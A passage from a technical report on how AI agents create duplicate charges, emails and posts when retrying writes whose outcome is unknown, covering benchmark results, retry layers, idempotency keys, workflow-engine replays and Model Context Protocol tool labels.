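3. Put the same agent in the second world, with a delay *δ* longer than *T*. Until it sends the second request, the original has not committed, so every read returns what it would have returned in the first world.
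4. Since the observations are the same, the agent acts the same way and sends the second request.
5. The original request then commits as well, and B pays twice.

Li states the result for *δ* > *T* + *λ*, where *λ* is the time a committed change takes to show up in reads, but the argument requires only *δ* > *T*. For example, if an agent always decides within ten minutes, it will fail on a charge that takes eleven. Waiting longer would only raise the delay at which the agent fails, and a more intelligent agent would have the same observations.

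The proof depends on several conditions, and changing any of them offers a way out.

- The delay has no known limit. If the service guarantees that every request has either committed or died within a time *Δ*, the agent can wait until *t*₀ + *Δ* + *λ*, read once and act on the answer. Li notes that few services document such a limit.
- Reads show only committed changes. A status lookup that distinguishes "still pending" from "ended without effect" would give the agent different observations in the two worlds. So would a confirmed cancellation of the first request.
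- A second request adds a second charge. This stops being true if the action is idempotent or the service honours a key sent with the first request.
- The agent must finish the job by itself. An agent that may stop, or ask someone with better information, can avoid the duplicate at the price of a delay or an unfinished job.

### How long to wait

Li measured the downside of waiting, using a layer between the agent and its tools. When the agent tried to repeat a write whose outcome was unknown, the layer held the request until the assumed maximum commit delay had passed since the original. It also waited out the lookup's documented lag, then checked for the original write and sent the repeat only if the original was missing. Li tested four models with two kinds of late commit. In one, the original always committed after 90 seconds. In the other, the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours,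 with each doubling of the delay equally likely.

| Assumed limit | Exactly once, 90-second delay | Minutes per run | Exactly once, variable delay | Minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting layer | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| 60 seconds | 43% | 3.2 | 42% | 2.9 |
| 2 minutes | 99% | 3.8 | not tested | – |
| 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| 15 minutes | not tested | – | 71% | 14.3 |
| 1 hour | not tested | – | 84% | 49.9 |

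With the fixed delay, waiting works as soon as the assumed limit exceeds the true one, and it adds less than a minute to the average run. With the variable delay, each improvement costs more than the last. The chance that a limit of *Δ* seconds covers a delay from this distribution is

ln(*Δ*/40) / ln(7200/40)

which is 87% for one hour (82% in the cases Li happened to draw). To cover 99% of the delays, an agent would have to wait about 114 minutes.

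A hypothetical policy that could see requests in flight, and so waited only as long as necessary, succeeded in 99% of the variable-delay runs and took 19.5 minutes on average. Agents that had keys available on every write reached 92% in under a minute. The variable delays are Li's modelling choice, so the percentages would differ at a real service. An operator who doesn't know how long requests can stay in flight can't tell which column of the table applies.

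Agents that chose to wait did badly because they counted from the timeout rather than from when the write took effect. In the billing job, suppose the agent submits the email to finance at second 0 and the request times out at second 30. The Sent folder lags by two minutes, so the agent waits two minutes, searches at second 150 and finds nothing. But the email goes out at second 90 and appears in the folder at second 210. By then the agent has sent another one. All 123 agents in LIMBO that waited at least a minute before repeating a late write ended up with a duplicate, and nearly all of them used lookups that lagged. Of the 84 that never repeated the write, all but about 1% had exactly one effect.

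### Stale reads and missing ones

A stale read returns an older state because the lookup does not yet reflect a committed change. Search indexes, Sent folders, and databases that copy their data to several machines often return stale reads. To the agent, a stale read looks the same as a late commit, but it is easier to handle. The effect already exists at the timeout, so the agent only has to wait out the documented lag.

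When an acknowledgement was lost and the agent read back before repeating the write, duplicates followed in 13.4% of cases if the lookup lagged and 0.8% if it was always current. Documentation also helps prevent duplicates. After Li deleted every statement about lag and consistency from the tool descriptions, the overall duplicate rate in the affected runs rose from 22% to 34%.

Surprisingly, frontier models in LIMBO duplicated writes more than twice as often when they could look up whether a write had taken effect as when they could not. Under faults in which the write took effect at least in part, they duplicated posts in 13% of episodes on a social platform that cannot list posts. Where a lookup was available, they duplicated writes without protection against repetition in 28% of episodes when the lookup was current and 31% when it lagged.

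The agents' next step explains most of this. Agents without a lookup asked the operator in 87% of episodes. Those with one nearly always used it and trusted an empty answer, even though the request could still be in flight. LIMBO's operator always tells the truth, knows the real state of every failed write and answers within 15 simulated minutes, which is a generous assumption about an on-call engineer at night. Li also tested an operator who never answered, and the duplicate rate across all kinds of write hardly changed (26% against 28%). This suggests that agents who get no reply mostly don't resend, in which case a post that never went out stays missing.

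Services should keep their lookups, which bring lost acknowledgements down to 0.5%, but each lookup should also return the time up to which its answer is complete and any requests still pending. An agent could then treat "no charge found" as applying only up to that time.

### Retries below the model

Client libraries often retry a call automatically, before the agent can decide whether to. Two charges to B would then appear in the trace as one successful call, with no timeout for the model or an overseer to investigate.

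In LIMBO, a layer of such silent retries cut exactly-once success from 72% to 50% overall. The results for individual models show that a better model is no defence:

| Model | No added layer | Silent retry after timeouts, server errors and rate limits | Retry only after rate limits and temporary unavailability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 79% | 51% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 51% | 77% |
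| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 51% | 74% |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 59% | 48% | 59% |

The layer cut the strongest model's lead over the weakest from 20 points to 3, because the duplicates existed before any model could read a result. The last column suggests limiting automatic retries to refusals, which in LIMBO always mean that the service has done nothing. Retries did no harm when Li limited them this way. An operator who copies this setting should first confirm that a refusal from the real service also means it has done nothing.

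Someone relying on ordinary monitoring could easily mistake the harmful layer for an improvement, because only the count of committed effects got worse. Average tool calls per run fell from 8.7 to 6.6, simulated time from 1.7 minutes to 0.7, and the share of tasks that counted as done stayed at 100%.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic retries with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Its simplest recovery method repeats a failed call up to three times, with a longer pause each time. When acknowledgements went missing, this method created duplicates in 512 of 960 trials. These included all 400 trials on five workflows where nothing in the service blocked a repeat. A database migration had no duplicates, because the database refused to apply the same change twice. When the fault occurred before the service had changed anything, retrying caused no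 duplicates in runs by agents that could otherwise do the task.

Woo and colleagues surveyed agent software in October 2026 and found retry features in common frameworks, but no controlled evaluation of them. Google's Agent Development Kit has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times and gives the model guidance, and LangChain offers retry middleware for tools. Anyone who runs an agent should check the retry settings of the framework, the tool server and the client library separately, because retries at different levels multiply. If two layers each make up to four attempts, one tool call can become 16 requests.

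### A wrapper that checks before it retries

Software around the tool call can also do the checking for the agent. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues built a wrapper that works as follows.

1. Send the action with an idempotency key.
2. Read the response. If it is a clear success or a clear failure, return that.
3. If the response is ambiguous, pause and then run a verifier, a read-only check written for that particular action. It returns true, false or unknown.
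4. On true, return success. On false, send the action again with the same key. On unknown, go on to the next round.
5. When the allowed rounds run out, return failure.

They tested it with Gemini Flash-Lite on two simulated jobs. One was to activate a customer and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. At the highest fault level, each call had a 35% chance of a timeout after dispatch, along with smaller chances of delayed visibility, partial success and a conflict with another writer. Each figure comes from 25 runs:

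| Job and fault level | Duplicates, baseline | Duplicates, wrapper | Task success, baseline | Task success, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer, low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Activate customer, medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Activate customer, high | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Record invoice, low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Record invoice, medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Record invoice, high | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

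The reductions in duplicates are large, and four of the six are statistically significant at the 5% level. But the baseline agent was prompted to retry failed calls without checking external state and to omit idempotency keys, which is the behavior the wrapper prevents. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the wrapper would help an agent that was free to check for itself.

Li rebuilt the check-before-retry step as a wrapper and ran it around four models that had not been told to check before retrying. Exactly-once success rose from 59% to 62% for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and changed by at most one point for the other three, which already checked before they retried. Such a wrapper is therefore mainly useful for weaker models, at least on LIMBO's mix of faults.

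A smaller comparison by Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues suggests that checking matters more than retrying. On the customer job at medium faults, the baseline succeeded in about 58% of runs, a version that checked but never retried in about 80%, and the full wrapper in about 72%. The full wrapper produced duplicates in 28% of runs, and the check-only version in 20%. The differences between these two versions are too small to rank them, but retrying brought no visible benefit.

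The algorithm's last step has a more serious problem. If the verifier returns unknown in the final round, the wrapper reports failure, even though the action may have taken effect. The experiments allowed only one retry per action. With that limit, the published algorithm, read literally, resends the action, leaves the loop and returns failure without checking the response, even if the retry worked. The program used in the experiments may differ from the published version. The success scores would not reveal the fault, because they come from the final state of the simulated world and not from what the wrapper returned.

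The wrapper also hides ambiguous states from the model. If the welcome message is delivered but the agent receives "failure", the agent has good reason to retry, and an operator reading the trace will see only a failed call. Such retries could explain some of the remaining duplicates, though the paper does not break them down by cause.

A wrapper that returns only success or failure needs a third value, "unknown". After the last attempt, it should read the response and, if the outcome is still unclear, return "unknown" with the time of each attempt and the result of each check. The runtime in Xu's *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) does something similar. It records an action as in flight before sending it, and if a repeat request arrives while that record is still open, it reports the outcome as ambiguous.

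Xu's tests also show that a runtime can prevent duplicate actions without knowing whether the original action took effect. In one set, Xu killed the runtime after the target system had carried out an action but before the runtime had recorded it. With the follow-up check against the target switched off, no action ran twice, but all 100 outcomes stayed ambiguous.

The wording of a wrapper's message also affects how the model behaves. Li's own, more elaborate wrapper told the model that the wrapper would verify before any identical retry. GPT-6 Sol then became less cautious about late commits. The share of episodes in which it asked the operator fell from 12% to 3%, the share in which it checked and retried rose from 59% to 88%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The wrapper's check was no better than the model's at detecting a request still in flight, so the announcement led the model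 to retry more often when asking would have been safer. Li suggests telling the model that the outcome is uncertain without promising to resolve it.

All of these wrappers depend on a retry repeating the same action. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) examines agents that regenerate a whole block of calls after a failure, and the new block can differ from the original. Some of the resulting damage consisted of deletions and new, incorrect writes, which neither a duplicate check nor an idempotency key would catch. The paper recommends limiting what an agent may write during recovery, and it warns that an agent should not treat evidence of what the failed block did as permission to undo it.

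### Estimating duplicates in a live system

To turn LIMBO's percentages into a figure for a live system, an operator also needs to know how often each fault occurs. The expected number of duplicates per day from one kind of fault is

*D* = *N* × *q* × *d*

where *N* is the number of writes per day, *q* the share of writes hit by the fault, and *d* the chance that the agent then creates a duplicate. Take 10,000 writes a day and assume that 0.1% of them lose their acknowledgement. That loss rate is an assumption for the sake of the example, not a measurement. It puts ten writes a day at risk:

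| What handles the timeout | *d* | Duplicates per day | Duplicates per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model that reads back | 0.5% | 0.05 | about 18 |
| Weaker model | 18% | 1.8 | about 660 |
| Automatic retry, no protection in the service | 100% | 10 | about 3,650 |

The first row is the least certain because it comes from agents that were explicitly told to act exactly once, using a mix of services that may not resemble the mix in any real deployment. At 9%, the upper end of Li's interval for GPT-6 Astra, the ten risky writes would produce almost one duplicate a day.

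Less common faults can cause more duplicates than lost acknowledgements do. If the transport delivered one write in 10,000 twice (also an assumed figure), a frontier model's 74% duplicate rate would add 0.74 duplicates a day. That is about 15 times as many as in the first row, even though the fault is one-tenth as frequent.

A count of duplicates also leaves out the opposite error. Suppose another ten requests a day get lost on the way to the service. An agent that never retries would create no duplicates, but ten customers a day would not be billed until somebody followed up.

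To measure *q* rather than assume it, an operator has to count the writes that committed without the caller receiving confirmation. The operator can't get this count from the agent's trace, and has to match the library's log of individual attempts against the service's ledger instead.

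## Making repeated actions harmless

Each option for B's timed-out charge depended on finding out what had happened to the first request. That no longer matters if the request is idempotent, meaning that sending it again has no further effect. Brooker (2014) suspects that no general method can make every kind of side effect happen exactly once, and calls idempotence the simplest solution that works well in practice.

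An idempotency key is an identifier that the client generates and sends with a request. It turns "charge B $100" into something closer to "carry out payment 1042, for $100, unless it has already gone through".

### The life of a key

The payment company Stripe describes its version in *Idempotent requests*. Applied to B's charge, it works like this.

1. Before the first attempt, the client creates a key of up to 255 characters. Stripe suggests a random identifier. The client sends it in a header, next to the customer and the amount.
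2. The service looks up the key and finds nothing, so it starts the charge.
3. The service saves the status code and text of its response under the key. It also needs the original parameters, to compare with those of any later request.
4. The response gets lost and the client's timer runs out.
5. The client sends the same request with the same key. The service finds the key, leaves B's card alone and returns the saved response.

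The Idempotent-Replayed header marks the second response as a copy. If the tool server drops that header, the trace shows a timeout followed by an ordinary success, and a reader can't tell which of the two requests charged B.

The second request may also differ from the first or arrive at an awkward moment. Stripe's rules for version 1 of its API, which *Advanced error handling* sets out in more detail, lead to these results when the first request does charge B:

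| Second request | Response | Charges to B |
|---|---|---|
| Same key, first request finished | The saved response | 1 |
| Same key, first request still running | Error 409 (conflict) | 1 |
| Same key, but $120 instead of $100 | Error, because the parameters differ | 1 |
| Same key, after Stripe has deleted it | A new charge | 2 |
| New key | A new charge | 2 |

After a 409, an agent should wait and retry with the same key, because a new key can start a second charge. It shouldn't count the 409 as a success either, because the first request is still running and may fail. This differs from the advice in AWS's *Idempotency and retries*, a guide for developers on Amazon's cloud platform, which recommends treating a duplicate-request error as success because the first attempt has usually succeeded.

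The error for changed parameters protects against accidentally reusing a key. To correct the amount, a client must first confirm that the original charge has not succeeded and is not still running, then use a new key.

Services keep keys for very different periods. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in version 1 and has a 30-day window in version 2, while Amazon Pay keeps them indefinitely. The payment company Checkout.com keeps them by default for 24 hours for real payments but for 120 seconds in its test environment (*Idempotency*, 2024). A retry after three minutes would create a duplicate in testing but not in production.

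An agent's task can easily outlast a 24-hour key. Suppose the charge to B times out on Friday evening, the agent asks a person for approval to retry, and the answer comes on Monday. When an outcome is still unknown after 24 hours, Stripe advises the client to look up the charge instead of retrying with either the old key or a new one. If the lookup doesn't settle the matter, the client should contact Stripe's support staff.

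Stripe treats the outcome of a request that returns HTTP 500 as indeterminate, but version 1 saves the 500 and returns it to every retry with the same key. The key still prevents a second charge, but retrying won't show whether the first charge went through. Under version 2, a retry tries to complete the failed work and returns an updated response.

Besides preventing the duplicate, Amazon prefers its services to answer a repeated request with a response that has the same meaning as the first. Malcolm Featonby, an engineer there, explains why in *Making retries safe with idempotent APIs* (2021). If a service answered "resource already exists", the caller wouldn't know whether its own earlier request or somebody else's had created the resource. A client that repeats a request to launch a rented server therefore gets the same server back, perhaps now marked "running" instead of "pending". If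 someone has shut the server down in the meantime, a late retry launches nothing and returns the old server marked "terminated". An agent that checks only for a success code would then wrongly report that the server is working.

Keys also make the records easier to match. Amazon's audit log includes the key, and so does the description of the server created by the request. An investigator can therefore trace the server back to that request, which a ledger row without a key does not allow.

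### Why a key is enough

Li proves that keys solve the problem that read-backs could not. An agent that resends a request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement will produce exactly one effect if the service carries out each key's request at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped.

Let *x* be the number of times B's charge commits. Every copy of the request carries the same key, including one that is still in transit, so *x* ≤ 1. The agent stops only when the service confirms a charge, so *x* ≥ 1. Therefore *x* = 1. The argument covers all five hidden outcomes of the first request:

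| First request | Effect of the retry |
|---|---|
| Never arrived | Charges B |
| Committed, response lost | None; the saved response comes back |
| Still in flight | Charges B if it arrives first, and the original then has no effect |
| Stopped halfway through a batch | Charges the remaining customers |
| Delivered twice | None; the second delivery had no effect either |

The agent still can't tell a request that never arrived from one in flight, but it no longer needs to, because resending is now the right action in both cases.

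The proof depends on several things that real services may not provide.

- The service must record the key and make the charge in one all-or-nothing transaction. Featonby warns that otherwise a service might create the resource and fail to record the key, or record the key and create nothing. In the first case a retry duplicates the charge, and in the second a retry may get a success for a charge that doesn't exist.
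- The key must outlast every retry and every copy still in transit.
- The service must eventually confirm the charge. A 500 that comes back forever breaks this condition, and so does a declined card. An agent that gives up has made at most one charge, possibly none.
- The key must cover every place where the request could run. According to AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests*, repeating a launch with the same key in a different region starts another server. An agent that reacts to a timeout by trying the next region gets two.
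- Any other service that does part of the work must also recognise repeats. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* tells services to pass the key on to everything they call. If the billing service recognises a key but its receipt mailer doesn't, B may pay once and get two receipts.

The service must also apply the idempotency key. Salesforce's *Prevent Record Duplication with Idempotent Record Writes* describes a case where it doesn't. If the response is larger than 9 MB, the request succeeds but the key has no effect, so a retry creates a duplicate, and the caller sees no error from either request.

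A common standard might make such exceptions easier to find. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose that services publish their rules, including when keys expire. They also define separate error codes for a missing key, a key reused with different content and a first request that is still running. In the October 2026 version, which is still a draft, they warn that a client without prior knowledge of a service can't assume it will respect a key. Shopify, which runs online shops, requires keys for some writes.

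### Choosing the key

The proof assumes the key has already been chosen, but someone has to decide which requests should share one. Suppose the charging tool takes a customer, an amount and a free-text note, and B owes $100 on each of two invoices. Both attempts to charge for one invoice should share a key, and the charge for the other invoice should have a different one. Four common ways of forming keys achieve this to different degrees.

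The first option is to give each intended charge its own random key and save the key before the first attempt. The two invoices then get different keys, and a retry reuses the saved key. This fails if the harness keeps the key only in memory, crashes, and creates a new one after restarting. Stripe therefore tells developers to store the key if their program may retry after a restart. The method also fails if an agent loses track of a charge and plans it again, since each plan gets its own key.

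Building the key from the invoice number solves that second problem, and Stripe similarly suggests using a shopping cart ID. But this key can be too broad. If B pays one invoice in two instalments of $50, the second request will look like a repeat of the first. The service will return the saved success response instead of processing the second payment, and the agent will report that B has paid in full when B still owes $50.

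Another method is to compute the key from the request itself. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends a hash of the workflow's ID, the type of task and the content of the request. No one has to store this key, because the same inputs always produce it. However, B's two invoices lead to identical requests in the same workflow, so both get the same key and the second charge never happens. Featonby reports that Amazon found hashing the parameters unreliable for this reason, since a customer may want two identical servers.

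Hashes can also miss a retry when a language model writes the arguments, because the wording may change. If the first note is "Invoice 1042" and the retry has "Payment for invoice 1042", the two hashes differ and B pays twice. A developer can reduce this risk by hashing only the fields that identify the charge. AWS's *Idempotency*, the guide to a software library for small cloud programs, describes an option to select these fields. If the tool required an invoice number, a hash of that number would distinguish B's two invoices and stay the same however the note was worded.

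A third design adds the time, so that identical charges made on different days get different keys. The wrapper by Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues uses

*k* = hash(agent, action type, arguments, time bucket)

The bucket's length isn't given, so suppose it is five minutes. The agent sends the charge at 10:04:50, the request times out at 10:05:20, and a key computed for the retry falls in the next bucket. Because the key is new, the service charges B again. If the starting time is random, the chance that a retry *r* seconds later gets a new key is *r*/*w*, where *w* is the bucket's length in seconds and *r* is at most *w*. For a 30-second timeout and a five-minute bucket, that is 10%.

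A longer bucket reduces this error but suppresses more legitimate charges, and no bucket length eliminates both problems. If buckets are *w* seconds long, two identical charges made *d* seconds apart share a key with probability 1 − *d*/*w* when *d* is less than *w*. With one-hour buckets, only 0.8% of retries made after 30 seconds get a new key, but two identical legitimate charges made ten minutes apart share a key 83% of the time.

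In this design, the wrapper does compute the key once and reuse it for its own retries. But it can return a failure even though the first charge went through, and the danger arises when the model then issues the call again.

The fourth method has the model choose the key, because the conversation shows whether a charge is a retry. In one LIMBO run, Claude Opus 5.5 retried a post with the key "lumen-7.11.2-announce-mastodon", which names the product version and the platform, and only one post was created. But another agent added "-retry1" to the key when it retried a request, so the service treated the retry as an unrelated request and carried it out.

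| Key | Two separate $100 charges to B | Retry with a reworded note | Retry after a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per intended charge, saved first | Both go through | Error, no duplicate | No duplicate |
| Hash of all arguments | Second one suppressed | Duplicate | No duplicate |
| Hash with a time bucket | Second one suppressed if in the same bucket | Duplicate | Duplicate if in a later bucket |
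| Chosen by the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Duplicate if the model no longer has the key |

The saved key is the safest option, partly because the service returns an error that someone can investigate if a retry has different arguments. A charge wrongly suppressed as a duplicate appears as a success in both the trace and the final report, so the error may go unnoticed until somebody compares the ledger with the invoices. The harness should create and store the key, but it needs an identifier from the job itself, such as an invoice and instalment number, to distinguish a retry of "charge B $100" from a new charge for the same amount.

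### What happened when every write accepted a key

In LIMBO's standard version, two of the eleven kinds of non-idempotent write accept keys. Li thinks the share may be lower in many real services. To measure the effect of keys, Li added a key parameter and one sentence of documentation to each of the other nine and changed nothing else. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash ran the same jobs against the same faults.

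The overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Nobody had told the agents to use the keys, but they attached them in 98% of the episodes with a fault. Li also tested the more elaborate wrapper, or "guard", which checks before repeating a write and attaches a key automatically wherever the service accepts one. These are the duplicate rates by fault:

| Fault | Standard services | Standard, with guard | Keys on every write | Keys on every write, with guard |
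|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 9% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Server error after the write went through | 21% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Late commit | 61% | 68% | 9% | 7% |
| Interrupted batch | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 74% | 7% | 0% |

The second column shows what client software can do by itself. The guard eliminates duplicates wherever a read-back can reveal what happened, but it doesn't reduce those caused by redelivery or late commits. Keys sharply reduce both kinds.

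With keys on every write and the guard in place, ordinary software achieved exactly-once success in 99% of the episodes. Even the hypothetical policy that could see requests in flight reached only 87% with the standard services, and nearly all of its remaining duplicates came from redelivery of writes without keys.

Some duplicates remained because the two requests didn't carry the same key. Li examined the late commits in which the agent sent the write again:

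| Keys on the two requests | Repeated writes | Share that created a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Same key on both | 432 | 0% |
| No key on the first request | 56 | 68% |
| New key on the second request | 2 | 100% |

An agent has to include an idempotency key in its first request. Adding one after a timeout is too late, because the original request is still in transit without it. When a request is redelivered, the agent sees no error that would lead it to add a key.

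When the guard attached keys automatically, 7% of late commits still led to duplicates. One plausible explanation is that the guard added its own key to a first request that had none, and the model then supplied a different key for the retry. Li recommends that the harness assign one key to each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies on a retry, which would prevent this mismatch.

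Li also measured how much of the explained variation in duplicates came from the model and how much from the service's rules, such as whether it accepts a key. For faults that a read-back can resolve, the model accounted for 53% and the rules for 30%. For late commits and redelivery, the model accounted for 8% and the rules for 81%. Changing the harness made little difference. GPT-5.6 Sol created duplicates in 35% to 37% of episodes across a minimal harness and three commercial or open-source ones. It created no duplicates in any of the harnesses once every write accepted a key.

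These results come from simulated services that honour every key. The longest delay was two hours, so the experiment did not test whether keys still work after longer delays, such as a weekend. Li added the experiment after registering the study's main hypotheses, which makes it exploratory, though an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Sanjana Gopnal Swamy's IdempotencyBench (2026) reached a similar conclusion using scripted agents instead of language models. It counts repeated actions in a hidden ledger under several retry rules. According to Li's summary, Gopnal Swamy argues that whether an action happens exactly once depends on the system that carries it out, not on the wording of the prompt, and that keys protect against repeats only if they stay the same across retries. Li's runs add evidence of how often a real model changes its key, which scripted agents can't provide.

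### Actions that need no key

Some actions, such as marking an invoice as paid, are idempotent, meaning they are safe to repeat without a key. None of the frontier models in LIMBO duplicated an idempotent write. HTTP, which most web services use, defines PUT (replace this record) and DELETE as idempotent, but not POST (often used to create a record) or PATCH (change part of one).

An action designed to be safe to repeat can still do damage if someone else makes a change between attempts. *Faux idempotence* points out that an attempt to do X twice often becomes X, then Y, then X, where somebody else controls Y. Suppose an agent sets a customer's billing address and the request times out. The customer then corrects the address online, and the agent's retry overwrites the correction. The final address is the one the agent requested, so neither its trace nor a read-back will show a problem.

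A conditional write prevents a repeated request from taking effect twice by having the service check the current state and make the change in a single step. LIMBO's ticket service, for example, can change a ticket to "resolved" only if its status is still "open". This condition isn't specific enough if a customer reopens the ticket after the first request resolves it, because a late retry will find it open and resolve it again. Checking a version number that rises with every change would stop the retry.

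The same approach works for creating records. If a payments table allows only one row per invoice number, a second attempt to insert the row has no effect. The constraint works much like an idempotency key that lasts as long as the row. AWS recommends such constraints to developers who control the database, and warns against increasing a counter without a condition, since each retry would increase it again.

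A conditional write checks the current state and changes it in a single step, so nothing can come between the check and the change. An agent that reads the state back before retrying doesn't have the same protection, because the original request can still commit after the agent checks and before it retries.

### Recording the intention first

Neither method helps if the mail service doesn't accept keys and sends a new email for every request. In that case, the harness can keep its own list of completed actions. AWS advises agent developers to look for an earlier result before acting, return it if there is one, and otherwise run the action and record the result.

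That procedure fails if the harness crashes between the last two steps. The email to finance has been sent but not recorded, so the restarted harness finds nothing on the list and sends it again. If the harness instead records the email as sent before sending it, a crash between those steps means the finance team never gets the email.

A billing service can avoid this dilemma by storing the key and the charge in one database transaction. The harness can't, because its list and the mail server are separate systems. The best it can do is to make two entries, one before sending and one after the service confirms. After a crash, the list then shows one of three things:

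| Entry for the email | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| None | The harness never sent it | Send it |
| "Started" | It may or may not have gone out | Find out, or ask someone |
| "Completed" | The mail service confirmed it | Nothing |

If an entry is stuck at "started", the outcome is unknown, as it is after a timeout, so the harness should neither mark the email as failed nor resend it automatically. For an action that does accept keys, the entry should include the key and the exact arguments so that the harness can safely repeat the request, and the time so that it can tell whether the key may have expired.

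The first row holds only if the harness waits until the "started" entry is safely stored before it sends anything. In the default mode that AWS describes, a workflow program begins writing its "start" entry and runs the action without waiting for confirmation that the entry was saved. After a crash, the action may therefore have run even if its entry is missing.

An entry marked "started" can also mean that another copy of the program is still working. The library described in AWS's *Idempotency* lets unfinished entries expire once the program's time limit has passed, so that a crashed program doesn't block the job forever and another copy can do the work. If the job is a charge without an idempotency key, this retry could charge the customer twice, because the crashed program may already have sent the request.

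### Workflow engines that replay steps

Developers often run long agent jobs on a workflow engine, which saves the result of each step so that a job can survive a crash. After a restart, the engine reruns the program from the beginning, but when it reaches a step with a saved result, it uses that result instead of running the step again. Microsoft (2026) describes such an engine for its Agent Framework, in which agents that have finished don't run again after a restart.

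The engine can't guarantee that each action happens exactly once, because it can treat a step as complete only after saving the result. If a charge commits and the machine fails before the save, the engine's records are the same as if the charge had never been sent, so it has to either run the step again or stop.

AWS lets developers choose between these. By default, an interrupted step runs again. In the alternative mode, the engine waits for its "start" entry to reach storage before it runs the step, and a step that was interrupted raises an error after the restart. A retry rule could still run the step again in that mode, so a developer who wants only one attempt must also turn off retries. For a charge without a key, the two settings give:

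| When the crash happens | Default mode | One attempt only |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request leaves | B pays once, after the rerun | B pays nothing; the step is marked interrupted |
| After the charge, before the save | B pays twice | B pays once; the step is marked interrupted |
| After the save | B pays once | B pays once |

The second setting guarantees at most one attempt, which may never reach the payment service, although AWS's guide says at one point that it guarantees the step runs "exactly once end-to-end". The interrupted step looks the same in the first two rows, so someone still has to find out whether B paid.

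With a key, the default mode is safe as long as the program uses the same key after a restart. If the program creates a random key in its ordinary code and then crashes after charging B, the engine reruns that code, creates a different key and charges B again. AWS therefore tells developers to create the key in a separate step, so that the engine saves it and returns the same one on every replay. A crash before that save is harmless because no charge has used the key yet.

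Step size also affects how many actions a failure can repeat. Microsoft's framework can treat an entire agent as one step and save its response when it finishes. If the agent charges A and the machine fails during the charge to B, the engine has no saved response and would presumably restart the agent from the beginning, which could repeat both charges. The model may also word its calls differently on the second run, and then any key based on a hash of the arguments would not match the original. Making each tool call a separate step limits the risk of repetition to the call that was running.

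### What the Model Context Protocol promises

The Model Context Protocol lets a server label a tool with idempotentHint, meaning that an agent can safely repeat a call with the same arguments because it has no additional effect. The protocol's March 2026 post on tool labels lists the default as false, so a client should assume that an unlabelled tool is not idempotent.

The idempotent label, like the read-only label, is only a hint, and clients must treat it as untrusted unless they trust the server. Labelling a charging tool idempotent doesn't guarantee that the server will recognise a repeated charge. Even an accurate label leaves out most of what an agent needs to know, such as how long idempotency keys last and what happens if a request is repeated while the original is still running.

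The label also has no value for "idempotent if you send a key". If the key is an optional argument, two identical calls without it will charge B twice, so the label should be set to false. A server developer can make the label more useful by requiring the key, because identical calls must then include the same key and the label can be set to true.

The Model Context Protocol has no standard field for an idempotency key. Li calls for adding a standard key argument, a declared way to look up the result of every write, and documented limits on how long requests and lookups can lag. In spring 2026, the protocol's annotations group was discussing four draft proposals and still asking whether more annotations would be worth standardising.

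The Model Context Protocol's request ID can't replace an idempotency key, because it changes when the client sends the call again. A server can accept a key as an ordinary tool argument, or the protocol's general metadata field could carry the key so that the model doesn't have to copy it. Either way, the tool server must pass the key on to the payment service. If the server creates a new key for each call it receives, a retry by the agent can still repeat the payment, even though the server's own retries are safe.

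A server can also split the charge into two calls. Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, a server that needs to connect several calls issues a handle, which the client passes back as an ordinary argument. The first call could create a draft charge and return its handle, and the second could confirm that draft. If the first response gets lost, the agent creates another draft and no money moves. If the second response gets lost, the agent confirms the same draft again, and the service must ignore the repeat. Somebody also has to clear out the abandoned drafts.

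Neither a label nor a key parameter guarantees that repeating a call is harmless, so an operator should test each tool before relying on it. AWS recommends tests that include duplicate and failed requests. For the charging tool, the operator can send the same charge twice with the same key, pausing between the requests in one test and sending them simultaneously in another, and then count the charges in the service's ledger.

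## Handling work that stopped halfway

An idempotency key makes it safe to repeat the charge to B. But if A and B have paid and C's bank declines the card, someone still has to decide whether to finish the job, undo it or leave it as it is, and they need to know exactly which parts happened.

### Inside one call or between calls

Suppose the billing tool accepts a list, so the agent can charge A, B and C in one call. The service charges A and B and then crashes, and the call times out. The trace has only one entry for the call, which is consistent with anywhere from zero to three charges. There are four possible outcomes if the service works through the list in order, and 2³ = 8 if it processes the charges in parallel.

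If the agent instead makes one call per customer, the trace shows a success for A, a success for B and a decline for C. All three entries are correct, but none shows that the job is unfinished. A reader has to know from the instructions that the job needed three charges and an email. If the harness crashes after the charge to B, the trace ends with two successes.

A service may also return a success code after doing only part of the work, and a careless check will miss the unfinished part. In one job that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested, the agent records an invoice, and their check compares the invoice number and amount, because a check that only looks for a row would also pass a half-finished record. For a batch, the check has to look for every item on the list.

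### Resume, undo or leave

Before choosing, the agent or operator has to find out which items took effect and whether any request is still pending. If C's charge timed out but goes through after the agent has refunded A and B, C will be the only one who paid.

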